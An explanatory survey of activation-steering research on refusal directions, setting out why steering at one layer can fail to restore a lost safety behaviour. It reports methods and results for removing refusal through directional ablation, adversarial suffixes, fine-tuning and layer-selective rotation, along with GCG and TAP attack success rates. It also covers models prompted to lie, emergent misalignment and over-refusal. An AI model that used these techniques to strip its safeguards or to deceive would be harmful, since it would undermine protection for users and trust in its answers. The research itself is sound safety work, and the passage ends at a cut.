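# Why steering a language model at one layer can fail to restore a safety behaviour, and how the upstream cause is found

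## What is activation steering, and what does a safety direction measure?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it. The model computes vectors of numbers, called activations, as it turns a prompt into a reply, and steering adds a chosen vector to them or removes one from them. Researchers have used it to reduce invented answers, set a persona or style, and make chat models refuse more or fewer requests. Refusal of harmful requests is a common test case because developers train chat models to refuse them and a refusal is easy to recognise in the text.

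### The forward pass as a sum

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with one vector per token, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Neither replaces the vector it works on; each computes an output and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, writes the same sum out. After layer L the stream is

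h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the embedding and a₁ and m₁ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer 1 added, and so on upwards. One run from the embeddings to a prediction of the next token is a forward pass. Upstream means earlier in that pass, downstream means later.

A component's output stays in the residual stream until a later component writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier outputs in this way.

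An MLP reads from and writes to the stream at a single token position, while attention heads carry information between positions. A head takes the vector at a source token, transforms it linearly and adds the result, weighted by an attention score, to the stream at the destination token (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). Separate weights determine where a head attends (the query-key or QK circuit) and what it copies (the output-value or OV circuit). Each position receives information only from itself and the positions before it. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last position in the prompt, called the decision position. In a chat model, this position falls on the template, the fixed marker tokens that follow the user's text.

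In most current models, normalisation rescales the copy of the stream that a component reads, but the component's output is added to the unscaled stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the MLP update this way, with the MLP receiving Norm(h) and its output being added to h. The sum above therefore stays exact, but normalisation makes a vector of fixed length affect later components less where the stream is already long. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides by a positive number, and that division alone cannot change a quantity's sign.

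### A direction and a reading along it

To find a direction for refusal, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the stream at one layer and one token position, and average each set. The harmless mean subtracted from the harmful mean is the difference-in-means vector. Scaled to length one it becomes r, the safety direction. The projection of an activation h is then the dot product

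p = h · r

which is a single signed number for each prompt, layer and token position. The convention is that positive means more of the safety behaviour, so a high p goes with refusal.

Where the direction is computed, harmful prompts have a higher mean projection than harmless ones by construction, and the gap equals the distance between the two groups' mean activations. The two mean projections need not fall on opposite sides of zero, so whether they do has to be measured. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured cosine similarity to a refusal direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. It averaged 0.57 on held-out instructions that the model refused and −0.14 on those it accepted, so the averages did have opposite signs in this case.

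Steering along r comes in two forms.

| Intervention | Change to the activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | h becomes h + αr | p + α |
| Directional ablation | h becomes h − (h · r)r | 0 |

The right-hand column follows because r · r = 1. With α = 4, addition changes a projection of 3 to 7, and ablation changes it to 0. Neither affects the components perpendicular to r. Addition shifts the projection by the same amount for every prompt, while ablation subtracts each prompt's own p. This difference matters if fine-tuning or a prompt has already made p negative where the model should refuse, which is called a sign flip.

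### One direction for refusal, and what came after

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made refusal the standard example with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and picked one difference-in-means vector for each. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the vector's direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Adding the vector on 100 harmless instructions raised refusal rates. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

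Arditi and colleagues added the vector at a single layer, across all token positions, but ablated the direction at every layer and position. The ablation therefore shows that refusal suffers when no part of the model can use the direction, but not that any one layer controls refusal. The effect also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). On a standard test set, an equivalent edit to Llama-2 7B's weights had a success rate of 79.9% without the model's default system prompt and 22.6% with it. They wrote that "refusal direction" was a functional label and that the vector might instead represent harm or danger.

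Zhao and colleagues studied that last point in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction with the residual stream at the last token of the template. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for accepted harmless ones. At the end of the template, activations instead clustered by whether the model would refuse. A difference in means at the end of the instruction gave a harmfulness direction, and its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 on Llama-2.

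Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can produce refusals, so their geometry alone is weak evidence that they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues ran a test in which the two should have different effects. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make refusing words more likely without changing the model's assessment of the request, so a low projection along it is poor evidence that the model has failed to recognise harm.

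Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to accept harmful instructions that were not in the training examples, yet the harmfulness reading hardly moved, and the refusal representation gave similar results. A model can apparently lose the behaviour without a large shift in either reading. However, these readings average over all layers, so they could hide a change confined to a few layers.

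*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that suffices both to induce a behaviour and to suppress it reliably. In two models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, refusal triggered by safety training needed only one direction, and any of several directions worked about equally well. Five directions were not enough for refusal on instruction, where the prompt orders the model to decline everything. Ablation failed to suppress these refusals in the Llama model, and in the Qwen model it damaged the coherence of the text.

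Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts: crime, hate speech, requests beyond a model's abilities, questions too vague to answer and others. Typical cosines between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6. (Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so these overlap considerably but are not the same.) Steering along any of them nevertheless gave almost the same trade-off, with more refusal of harmful prompts and more refusal of harmless ones (over-refusal), though the style of the refusal varied. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets. Over-refusal may also be spread over more dimensions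 than ordinary refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that explaining 80% of the variance in activations took substantially more principal components for over-refusal than for ordinary refusal.

The 2024 finding therefore holds in a narrower form. Steering along one direction is enough to increase or reduce safety refusal, but other directions also work, and that one direction doesn't represent harmfulness or every kind of refusal.

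### What an added vector does downstream

Adding αr changes the projection at one layer, but the reply changes only if that affects what later components compute. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced these later effects in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each step of generation, they ran the model without steering, stored all the attention scores, and ran it again with steering while holding the scores at their stored values. The steered heads could then copy different content but not attend to different places. This reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, and by between 3 and 15% in individual tests. Holding the copied content fixed reduced the effect by 64%, and removing the vector from the MLPs' inputs reduced it by about 45%.

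The effect also runs through a small part of the network. Cheng and colleagues scored the connections between components with an approximate form of activation patching (copying activations from one run into another), and about 10% of the connections downstream of the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Vectors obtained by three methods acted through largely the same connections, although the cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. That may be why such different refusal directions work about equally well. They could also set 85 to 96% of the vector's coordinates to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the performance. They tested only refusal, at one steering layer per model, so the figures may not hold for other layers or behaviours.

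The search left out everything before the steering layer because steering doesn't change those activations within a single forward pass on the same text. It can affect earlier layers only after the model produces a different word and that word becomes part of the input.

### What a single site measures

A single-site intervention acts at one layer, whether at one token position or at all of them. Addition as Arditi and colleagues did it is single-site; their ablation is not. A projection read at one layer and position is likewise a reading at one site, and because the stream is a sum, the reading is a sum as well:

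p = e·r + a₁·r + m₁·r + … + a_L·r + m_L·r

Each term is the amount one upstream component wrote along the direction. Splitting p this way is called direct attribution. A p of 5 could come from one head that wrote 5, or from a head that wrote 9 and an MLP that wrote −4, and p alone does not distinguish the two cases.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could reproduce the effect of ablation at one site by removing the direction from the outputs of only some upstream components. Across four models, 28 to 48% of the components (13 of 27 in Gemma 2 2B) were enough to reproduce 88 to 101% of the effect. The remaining components had almost no effect in two of the models and a weaker effect in the other two, where the signal seems to be spread more redundantly. The researchers used a greedy search,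 which finds one set of components that works, not necessarily the only one.

Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions in all four models. In two of them, a single early attention block, 7 to 10 layers before the site, contributed more than many blocks closer to it. Some MLPs made negative contributions along the direction, such as those in layers 12 and 14 of Qwen3-4B. A site where the projection is large, or where steering works best, may therefore be well after the components that produced the signal.

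Arditi and colleagues had already traced one lost refusal back in this way. On Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models, they used an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. With the suffix in place, the activation at the last token aligned with the refusal direction about as little as it does for harmless requests. The eight heads that normally wrote most along that direction now wrote much less, because their attention had shifted from the harmful instruction to the suffix and they were copying from the wrong text. This result covers only one suffix on one small model, but there the low projection at the end of the prompt correctly reflected an earlier change in where those heads attended, and adding a vector downstream would leave that change in place.

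## Why can adding or subtracting a vector fail once the projection has changed sign?

Activation addition raises every prompt's projection by the same amount, the dose α. If an upstream change has only lowered the projection of harmful prompts, a suitable dose can raise it again. Addition can fail if the change has put harmful prompts below harmless ones along the safety direction, because no dose can reverse that order. It can also fail if refusal depends on something besides the projection and the change has altered that too. The two worked examples below treat these problems separately, using invented numbers.

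### The ordering problem

Suppose a model refuses exactly when the projection p at some layer exceeds +1. In the clean run, every harmful prompt has p = +4 and every harmless prompt has p = −2, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. Fine-tuning or a new system prompt then changes what an earlier component writes. Harmful prompts now have p = −3, while harmless ones still have p = −2.

| Intervention at this layer | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | The model refuses |
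|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean run | +4 | −2 | harmful prompts only |
| None, changed run | −3 | −2 | nothing |
| Add 2 | −1 | 0 | nothing |
| Add 3.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | harmless prompts only |
| Add 5 | +2 | +3 | everything |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Reflection about zero | +3 | +2 | everything |

Other doses would do no better, because addition preserves order. Let p_H be the projection of a harmful prompt and p_B that of a harmless (benign) one, with p_H ≤ p_B after the change. Then for every α, positive or negative,

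p_H + α ≤ p_B + α

If the left side exceeds the refusal threshold, so does the right side. Wherever the threshold lies, any dose that makes the model refuse the harmful prompt also makes it refuse the harmless one. The argument also holds if p sets only the probability of refusal, as long as that probability never falls when p rises. It extends to any rule for changing the projections that never reverses the order of two of them, such as doubling them all or setting them all to one value.

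Addition fails when harmful prompts project lower than harmless ones, whether or not the projection has changed sign. If harmful prompts had dropped only to −1, they would still be above the harmless ones at −2. Adding 2.5 would move the two groups to +1.5 and +0.5, and the model would again refuse only the harmful prompts. If instead every number in the example were 10 higher, including the threshold, harmful prompts would fall from 14 to 7, with harmless ones at 8. Addition would fail in the same way, although no projection had changed sign. A sign change therefore suggests that the two groups may have crossed, but confirming it requires a comparison with harmless prompts.

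Reflection reverses the order, so the proof doesn't cover it. Reflecting about zero moved both groups over the threshold, but reflecting about −0.75 would send harmful prompts to +1.5 and harmless ones to +0.5, which is the desired result. That result is fragile because the gap between the groups is now 1, down from 6 in the clean run, and a modest spread within each group would cause errors of both kinds. A harmless prompt that started at −5 would land at +3.5, and the model would refuse it.

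Some settings that worked on the clean model move the projection in the wrong direction on the changed one. Suppose a developer had been subtracting 2 to reduce over-refusal. In the clean run, this moved harmful prompts from +4 to +2, still above the threshold, and borderline harmless prompts from +2 to 0. In the changed run, it moves harmful prompts from −3 to −5. Doubling the projection to strengthen refusal would turn +4 into +8 in the clean run, but −3 into −6 in the changed one. The effect of ablation also reverses, lowering a harmful prompt's projection by 4 in the clean run and raising it by 3 in the changed one.

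Computing a new vector on the changed model can make the problem worse. The harmful mean minus the harmless mean is now −3 − (−2) = −1 along the old direction, so the new difference-in-means vector points partly against the old one. If later layers still refuse only at high values of p, adding the new vector makes refusal less likely. This happens because the upstream change reversed the order of the two group means. Some vectors also have a reversed effect on certain prompts in an unchanged model, but that is a separate problem.

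### The hidden-coordinate problem

The ordering example assumed that refusal depends on p alone. Suppose instead that the model refuses when a margin m is above zero, where

m = p + q − 1

and q is a second coordinate that the same upstream change has moved. For a harmful prompt in the clean run, p = 4 and q = 2, so m = 5 and the model refuses. In the changed run, p = −3 and q = −4, so m = −8. Steering that sets p back to exactly 4 gives m = 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, and the model still complies.

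The repair recovered 7 of the 13 points of margin that the change had removed. A refusal rate would not reflect this recovery, because it depends only on whether the margin is above zero. A larger dose could compensate for q, but p would have to exceed 5, which is higher than it was in the clean run. The larger dose would also affect harmless prompts. For example, a dose of 8.5 would raise the margin of a harmless prompt at p = −2 and q = 0 from −3 to +5.5.

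A fixed dose can also work when refusal depends on a second coordinate, q. Suppose a harmful prompt has p = −3 and q = +3, and a harmless one has p = −2 and q = 0. The harmful prompt is lower along the safety direction, but adding 2 to both gives margins of +1 and −1, so the model refuses only the harmful one. This may matter in practice, since Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction nearly perpendicular to refusal on one model, and fine-tuning hardly changed the harmfulness reading. The order-preservation argument therefore rules out a fixed dose only if nothing else that refusal depends on still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

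In a real model, q stands for several things. Some are features at the same layer and position but perpendicular to r. Later components read the whole vector, each through its own weights, and there is no reason for all of them to read exactly along a difference in means. To a first approximation the margin is w · h + c, where w collects the weight that later layers give to each direction and c is a constant. Splitting h into its part along r and a remainder h⊥ gives

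m = (w · r)p + w · h⊥ + c

Steering along r changes only the first term.

Attention heads after the steered layer also carry information to the decision position from the harmful words and the end of the instruction. Intervening only at the decision position leaves the vectors at those other positions as the upstream change made them. Adding a vector at every position changes them too, but it adds the same vector everywhere, regardless of how the upstream change affected each position.

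Finally, later layers can respond to other effects of the upstream cause. An altered head that shifted the projection onto r by −7 will usually have shifted the activations along other directions too, and adding 7 along r leaves those other shifts in place. If a later head responds to them, it may write a negative amount along r again, and the projection would then be wrong a few layers after the steered layer.

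If the weights after the steered layer are the same in both runs, these routes all pass through that layer's activations. Copying the clean activations at every position of that layer would then restore the clean output exactly, because later layers compute everything from them. Fine-tuning often changes the later weights too, and then even an exact copy may not restore the clean output.

### What the experiments support

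None of the experiments below measured the sign of a refusal projection before and after an upstream change and then corrected it at one layer. The full argument is therefore a derivation, and the experiments provide evidence only about individual steps in it.

The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied nearly produces the ordering problem. It lowered the projections of harmful prompts to about the level of harmless ones, without reversing the order of the two groups. Even when the projections are equal, adding a fixed amount of the vector at that position fails unless something other than the projection still separates the prompts.

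The most direct evidence for the hidden-coordinate problem concerns a different behaviour, namely when a reasoning model stops thinking. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) worked with a 7-billion-parameter model that often goes on reasoning long after it could have given the right answer. They averaged the model's activations before and after the point where its probability for the answer settles, then subtracted the first mean from the second. Adding this difference vector at layer 18 shortened the reasoning, with a correlation of −0.82 between dose and length.

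They then tried to train this effect into the weights. They trained only layers 0 to 18 and froze layers 19 to 27, so the frozen layers processed the new activations with their old weights. One training objective rewarded a large projection onto the halt vector once the model could already answer. The projection rose, but the behaviour got worse as they strengthened this objective. In the strongest version, the model wrote 43% more, its accuracy fell to 57%, and it stopped producing the marker that ends its reasoning.

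The other objective specified the entire activation at layer 18 as the unmodified model's own vector plus a fixed amount of the halt vector. After training on 24 problems, the model did about 25% less thinking on those problems, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. On five held-out sets, it did 20 to 24% less thinking, and accuracy stayed within about three points of the original. The result also depended on the direction. The same procedure cut thinking by 4% with an unrelated direction of equal size and increased it by 10% with a random direction.

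Jayabahu and Adeleke attribute the difference to drift perpendicular to the halt vector. For each unit of movement along that vector, models trained on the projection drifted at least 5.22 units in other directions, while those trained on the whole activation drifted at most 3.66. Models that drifted more also behaved worse. Jayabahu and Adeleke also tried adding a penalty on drift to the projection objective, which would have been the cleanest test of their explanation. However, the penalty also suppressed movement along the halt vector, so the test was inconclusive.

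The result shows that a projection can reach its target while the behaviour moves the other way, probably because the activation also changes in directions perpendicular to r. It does not show that steering itself causes those changes. Adding αr while the model runs changes the activation it is added to only along r, whereas training can also change the perpendicular part. Training in this study is therefore comparable to an upstream change that has already moved the activation in those other directions before steering. The study covers one model and no safety behaviour.

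A correction may also fail to carry over from one layer to the next. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors one at a time, each at a single layer, to improve mathematical reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Vectors at many layers gave similar gains. One possible reason was that, as an early vector passes through the network, it turns into the vector that training would have found at a later layer.

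A vector added at an early layer does not reproduce the vectors trained for later layers. Sinii and colleagues recorded how each early vector shifted the activations at every later layer and compared the shift with that layer's own trained vector. The cosine between them dropped quickly with distance, until the two were nearly perpendicular. The shifts were not random, though. In the Qwen model, the shifts for individual tokens always kept a cosine above 0.3 with their average. By the last layer, the average shifts from all but the final injection layer had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another.

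This means that setting p at one layer is not the same as setting the corresponding reading at later layers. Steering can still work, and vectors at most layers did improve accuracy. The researchers also trained two vectors constrained to be perpendicular to the original ones at layers 14 and 15, and neither matched the original's performance. Near-perpendicular shifts are therefore a reason to measure the later layers after steering, but they are only weak evidence about whether the behaviour will return.

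The same experiments suggest why a cause in the attention pattern may be hard to repair downstream. For the vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer, adding it only to what one head copies recovered the part of the gain that depended on attention, while adding it to what determines where any single head attends had little effect. Cheng and colleagues' results for refusal suggest the same pattern, so an added vector may push the model towards refusal without redirecting heads that a suffix has drawn away from the harmful instruction.

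Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models, this time with one vector at every layer. They scaled accuracy so that 0 is the recipient model's result without vectors and 1 is its result with vectors trained on it. Vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.74 on the base model but −0.34 on the instruction-tuned version, which was less accurate with them than without steering. Vectors that work on one model can therefore harm a closely related one. The comparison measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether a reversed projection was responsible.

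A direction may also separate groups of prompts at a layer where later computation makes little use of it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that on factual and word-completion tasks a trained classifier could tell the groups apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested, yet steering at early layers had no effect. A better predictor of steering's effect was whether the model's own output matrix, applied to the intermediate activation, already gave the right word. Across 24 pairs of concepts in each of five models, the best such score over all layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect. These tasks have one-word answers, so the exact predictor may not suit refusal. Still, the finding means that a real sign flip at some layer could have little to do with the lost behaviour.

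### Corrections that depend on the projection

One reply to the fixed-dose problem is to give each activation its own dose, and only when it is on the wrong side. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two such rules at a single layer. They fitted a direction and a boundary b that separate a model's honest answers from its dishonest ones. Both rules leave a token alone if its projection is at or above b. Below b they differ:

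| Rule | New projection when p < b |
|---|---|
| Steering to a target | t, a value within the range of honest answers |
| Steering to the mirror image | 2b − p at standard strength |

The target t is the mean projection of honest answers plus a chosen number of standard deviations. The further a token lies below the boundary, the further the mirror rule moves it, so a token just below the boundary hardly moves. A strength setting can lengthen or shorten the move.

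Herbster and colleagues made the models lie by using system prompts that told them to deflect questions about their own mistakes. On Llama-3.3-70B, uniform addition and both gated rules raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale, and layer 26 worked best. The projections of honest and dishonest answers were clearly separated on either side of the boundary, which is close to a measured flip caused by a prompt. However, the separation is partly by construction, because the researchers fitted the direction to tell these two kinds of answer apart.

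Uniform addition also worked, which fits the ordering argument. Honesty is wanted on every prompt, so steering doesn't have to keep any group below the boundary. Refusal is wanted only on some prompts. In the ordering example, take the boundary b = +1 and the target t = +4. Steering to the target sends both harmful and harmless prompts to +4, and the mirror rule sends them to +5 and +4 respectively, so the model refuses everything in both cases. It would refuse harmless prompts even if nothing upstream had changed, because they belong below the boundary and both rules move any projection they find there to the other side. Herbster and colleagues list refusal among the behaviours they have yet to test.

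A milder form of this problem appeared in the paper's results. On Llama, ordinary text from general benchmarks had projections near or below the honesty boundary, so steering to the target moved those tokens as if they were dishonest, and general performance fell. The mirror rule preserved performance best, presumably because it makes only small corrections near the boundary. Uniform addition lowered scores on all three general benchmarks.

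The gated rules therefore solve the problem of choosing a dose when p is negative, but they don't restore the order of harmful and harmless prompts. A gate based on another measurement could restore it, because the dose would no longer depend on p alone. For example, a developer could steer towards refusal only where the harmfulness direction indicates a harmful request.

Neither rule addresses the hidden-coordinate problem, because both change only the component along one direction. But Herbster and colleagues' results are evidence that hidden coordinates don't always block a repair. They used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that others had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which caused emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad examples). It scored 46.2% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, compared with 56.3% for the original model. With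 the direction from the original model, steering to the target raised the fine-tuned model's score to 79.4%, and the mirror rule raised it to 74.6%.

So a direction from the original model still worked after the fine-tuning. But both scores are far above the original model's 56.3%, and the same two rules had raised that model's honesty to 81.2% and 75.5%. The steering seems to have added a strong push towards honesty that works on either model. This restores the behaviour but doesn't show that the steering undid the upstream change. The main results for the fine-tuned model are honesty scores rather than projections, so they don't show whether its projection had crossed the boundary.

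### Choosing layers by their signs

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use the sign of the projection to decide which layers to steer. They pick one direction for the whole model and project the mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts onto it at each layer. They steer only the layers where the two means have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5-7B, both means were near zero in the early layers, separated to opposite sides of zero in the middle layers, and moved closer together towards the end.

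At the chosen layers, they rotate the activation within a plane that contains the direction, which leaves the activation's length unchanged. Unlike addition, rotation can reverse the order of two projections. A rotation by 180 degrees turns projections of −3 and −2 into +3 and +2, the same values that reflection about zero gives in the ordering example.

Dang and Ngo tested whether the method could remove refusal in eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method produced harmful answers to 74% of 104 harmful prompts, compared with 13% for an earlier rotation method that steered every layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, two of the three judges of harmfulness rated the earlier method higher. Scores on general benchmarks stayed close to those of the unsteered models. The method combines layer selection with a corrected form of rotation, and removing either one sharply reduced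 performance, so the sign rule does not explain all of the gains.

In the ordering example, the rule would detect the sign change. The product of the means is 4 × (−2) = −8 in the clean run, so the layer qualifies, but (−3) × (−2) = +6 in the changed run, so it no longer does. A developer who recalculated the means after the change would avoid steering at layers where the two groups no longer lie on opposite sides of zero. The refusals would return only if some other layer still qualified and steering there was enough. If the developer kept the old list of layers, they would continue steering at the flipped one.

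The rule can also miss a crossing when both groups change sign. If the mean projection fell to −3 for harmful prompts and rose to +2 for harmless ones, the product of the means would again be negative and the layer would qualify, even though the groups were on the wrong sides. Checking which mean is positive would catch this. Rotation changes two dimensions of the activation, whereas addition changes one, but hidden coordinates perpendicular to the rotation plane stay as the upstream change left them.

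### Feedback across layers

If later layers keep writing against the safety direction, a correction may have to continue past one site. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as successive steps of a process that a controller has to keep on course. The error e at layer k is the difference between the mean activation for the wanted behaviour and the mean for the unwanted one. With a steering vector u, and with w standing for disturbances that the layer itself introduces, the error at the next layer is

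e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k)

where the matrix A(k) describes approximately how the layer passes on a small change in its input.

Standard steering makes u proportional to the current error. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this leaves a residual error as long as a steady disturbance remains. Suppose, in an invented one-dimensional case, that A = 0.9, w = 1, and steering removes half the current error at each layer. The error then settles at about 1.8, the solution of e = 0.45e + 1, because a smaller error would also mean a smaller correction.

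Their controller also adds a multiple of the sum of past errors, called an integral term in control engineering. The sum remains when the current error reaches zero, so it can supply a constant correction. In the one-dimensional case, a steady u of about 1.1 cancels the disturbance and keeps the error at zero. In experiments on a pretrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a randomly initialised 150-layer network, the error levelled off above zero under ordinary proportional steering. The integral term removed this remaining error, but it first overshot, pushing the error well below zero. Adding a term that responds to the error's rate of change reduced the overshoot.

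The complete controller lowered the rate of toxic text from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama3-8B. The best earlier method compared reached 0.68% and 1.21% respectively. When the aim was to remove refusal, the controller's gains over plain difference-in-means steering were smaller. On Qwen2.5-14B, for example, its attack success rate was 92.7%, against 90.4% for difference-in-means. Nguyen and colleagues did not try to restore a safety behaviour that a model had lost.

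Of these replies, the controller comes closest to solving the hidden-coordinate problem. Its error is the difference between whole activations, so it can correct directions other than r, and it can act again if later layers bring the error back. However, the proof shows that the integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that some change to the layer's input could have produced. In the example, a shift in q that no such change could produce would remain, however much of this steering was applied.

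The controller doesn't solve the ordering problem. It computes its vectors in advance from the means of two sets of prompts, and its additive form adds the same vector for every prompt at a given layer, which preserves the order of the projections there. If harmful prompts have fallen below harmless ones at that layer, raising both groups at later layers can restore refusals only by also causing over-refusal, unless the later layers can still tell the prompts apart in some other way.

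## How well has steering at one layer restored a safety behaviour that was lost?

Steering at one layer has restored refusal almost fully in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what removed the behaviour (harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning, a steering vector or an edit to the weights), what the researchers put back, and at which layer they did so.

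### Strengthening what a layer still writes

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, report the most favourable results on fine-tuned models. They took versions of Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2-9b-it that others had fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial material. Such training can weaken refusal even when it contains nothing harmful. They computed a refusal vector r on the original model and used it to edit a single layer of the fine-tuned one. In the simplest version of the edit, each matrix W through which that layer writes to the residual stream becomes

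W′ = W + α r rᵀW

For an input x, the edit changes the layer's output along r from r · Wx to (1 + α‖r‖²)(r · Wx). It therefore scales the layer's existing output along r, whereas activation addition adds the same amount for every prompt.

Chhabra and colleagues tested which refusal direction to inject into the medical Llama, and at which layer. The best direction came from layer 14 in the original model and from layer 13 in the fine-tuned one. They measured safety with GCG, an attack that searches for an adversarial suffix. Before any repair, the attack succeeded on 31% of harmful requests. Injecting the original model's direction cut this to 4% at layer 13, but only to 20% at layer 14. Injecting the fine-tuned model's own direction lowered the rate only slightly at either layer (25% and 27%).

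They then asked whether the damage lay in layer 13 itself or in what reached it. Let W₁ and x₁ be an output matrix at layer 13 of the original model and the input to that matrix, and let W₂ and x₂ be the same for the fine-tuned model. The loss in the write splits into two parts:

r · W₁x₁ − r · W₂x₂ = r · (W₁ − W₂)x₂ + r · W₁(x₁ − x₂)

The part containing W₁ − W₂ is the loss from the changed matrix, and the part containing x₁ − x₂ is the loss from changed inputs. On harmful prompts, the layer's write had fallen by roughly a quarter, and almost none of that came from the changed matrices. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the shortfall starts in earlier layers, and that the injection replaces a signal that those layers no longer deliver.

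That conclusion is plausible but goes slightly beyond the measurement. Here x is the input to the layer's output matrices, so it has already passed through the layer's query, key and value weights or the first part of its MLP. Fine-tuning could have changed those weights too. The measurement does show that about three quarters of the write remained and that its sign had not changed, which is why multiplying it could help. If the write had turned negative, the same edit would have pushed the model further from refusal.

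The full method, SPECTRA, boosts only the part of the layer's output that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after the edit. In TAP, another model keeps rewriting the harmful request until the attack succeeds.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG | TAP | Plain harmful requests | Harmful requests in the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
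| Llama-2, medical | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8.45 → 7.05 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 | 21 → 0 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The Llama models had never stopped refusing plain harmful requests from the general test set, so the edit mainly made them more resistant to attacks and made them refuse more often within their field. Only the financial Gemma model had clearly lost ordinary refusal, and the edit restored it very well. On the legal and financial Llama models, the GCG attack still succeeded on more than 40% of requests.

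Chhabra and colleagues ran a new suffix search against the repaired models, so their results are more convincing than a test with old suffixes would have been. However, they tuned the strength of the edit for each model, did not test a random direction as a control, and gave no scores for the original models, so it is unclear how much of the original safety came back or whether boosting an unrelated direction would also have helped.

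They attribute the better results with the original model's direction to its being more selective. At the last prompt token, the boost along that direction was much larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, while the boost along the fine-tuned model's direction was only slightly larger on harmful prompts. But they measured this on SPECTRA and compared the directions using the simpler edit, so the explanation may not fully apply to that comparison.

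SPECTRA's selectivity probably also explains its low rate of over-refusal. On 1,000 harmless instructions, it changed the refusal rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. Activation addition raised the rate by at least 88.9 points on every model, though weaker steering would presumably have raised it less.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, use a related edit called ROSI, which changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, at all layers. It raised refusal of harmful requests from 81.3% to 99.5% on Yi-6B-Chat. On Llama-3.2-1B, refusal rose from 79.5% to 92.7%, while the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 99.2% to 95.9%. Abu Shairah and colleagues also report that ROSI restores refusal in "uncensored" models, which others had fine-tuned to ignore safety. Because ROSI acts at every layer, these results give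 little evidence about what steering at one layer can do. In Chhabra and colleagues' comparison, ROSI also caused more over-refusal than SPECTRA, with increases of 5.7 to 9.5 points.

### How much of the lost signal lies along one direction?

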